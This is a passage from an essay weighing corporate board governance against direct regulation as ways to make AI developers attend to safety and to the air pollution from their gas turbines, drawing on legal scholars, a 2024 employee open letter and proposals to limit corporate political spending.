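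Gatti also explains why boards serve investors fairly well with so little supervision. Executives' pay, the threat of a takeover, and competition for capital and staff all push managers to raise the share price, but nothing comparable pushes them towards safety or clean air. More specific contracts might help, but the lawyers who write them work for managers and investors.

In an open letter in June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI developers wrote that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to change this. They asked for the freedom to warn the public while government oversight was lacking. Ferreras quotes the letter in support of her second chamber, which is also a bespoke structure, though she wants the law to recognise it.

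Direct rules also bind all competitors, which matters a great deal for AI because a company with a cautious board may otherwise lose customers to one with a careless board. A limit on a turbine's exhaust applies to whoever runs the turbine, whether the developer, its landlord or a contractor, so the developer can't escape it by rearranging its leases. Strine recalls that visitors still arrive in London expecting fog. The fog was largely coal smoke, and it went away after the government regulated the smoke, without any reform of company boards.

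For AI models, the equivalent would be a law that forbade training or release until an independent evaluator had approved the safeguards. California's SB 53 doesn't require such approval.

The best reply is that boards can act before regulators can. Officials cannot write a test for an ability that nobody has seen yet, and the developer will see it first. OpenAI's staff had signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face break-in became public. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that governments can never make companies pay for every externality, and that some damage is far cheaper to avoid than to repair. Leaving coal unburned, for example, costs less than removing the pollution from the air. Tallarita himself accepts that good governance can help "in the transitional phase".

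This reply is convincing for models. Until regulators have the necessary knowledge and legal powers, someone inside the company has to be able to stop a training run, and a board with expert members and a duty to put safety first is better than one without them. The reply is much weaker for the turbines. Regulators have understood nitrogen oxides for decades, the equipment to remove them is on sale, and developers have no special knowledge of gas combustion that regulators lack. Legislatures could tighten the limits or put a price on carbon without new research. xAI's early months in Memphis also show that a company can use a gap in the rules to pollute more.

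Companies also influence whether those rules are adopted. Strine points out that many American companies advertise their net-zero goals while paying to obstruct climate policy. He would require a supermajority of stockholders to approve any plan for political spending, ban gifts to partisan committees, and make directors confirm that the recipients' views match the company's stated values. At a company like Meta, the threshold would have to exceed the founder's own share of the votes, or the founder could approve the plan alone. The proposal would still make it harder for a developer that claims to care about the climate to fund opponents of stricter turbine permits, which might help people living downwind more than another board committee would.
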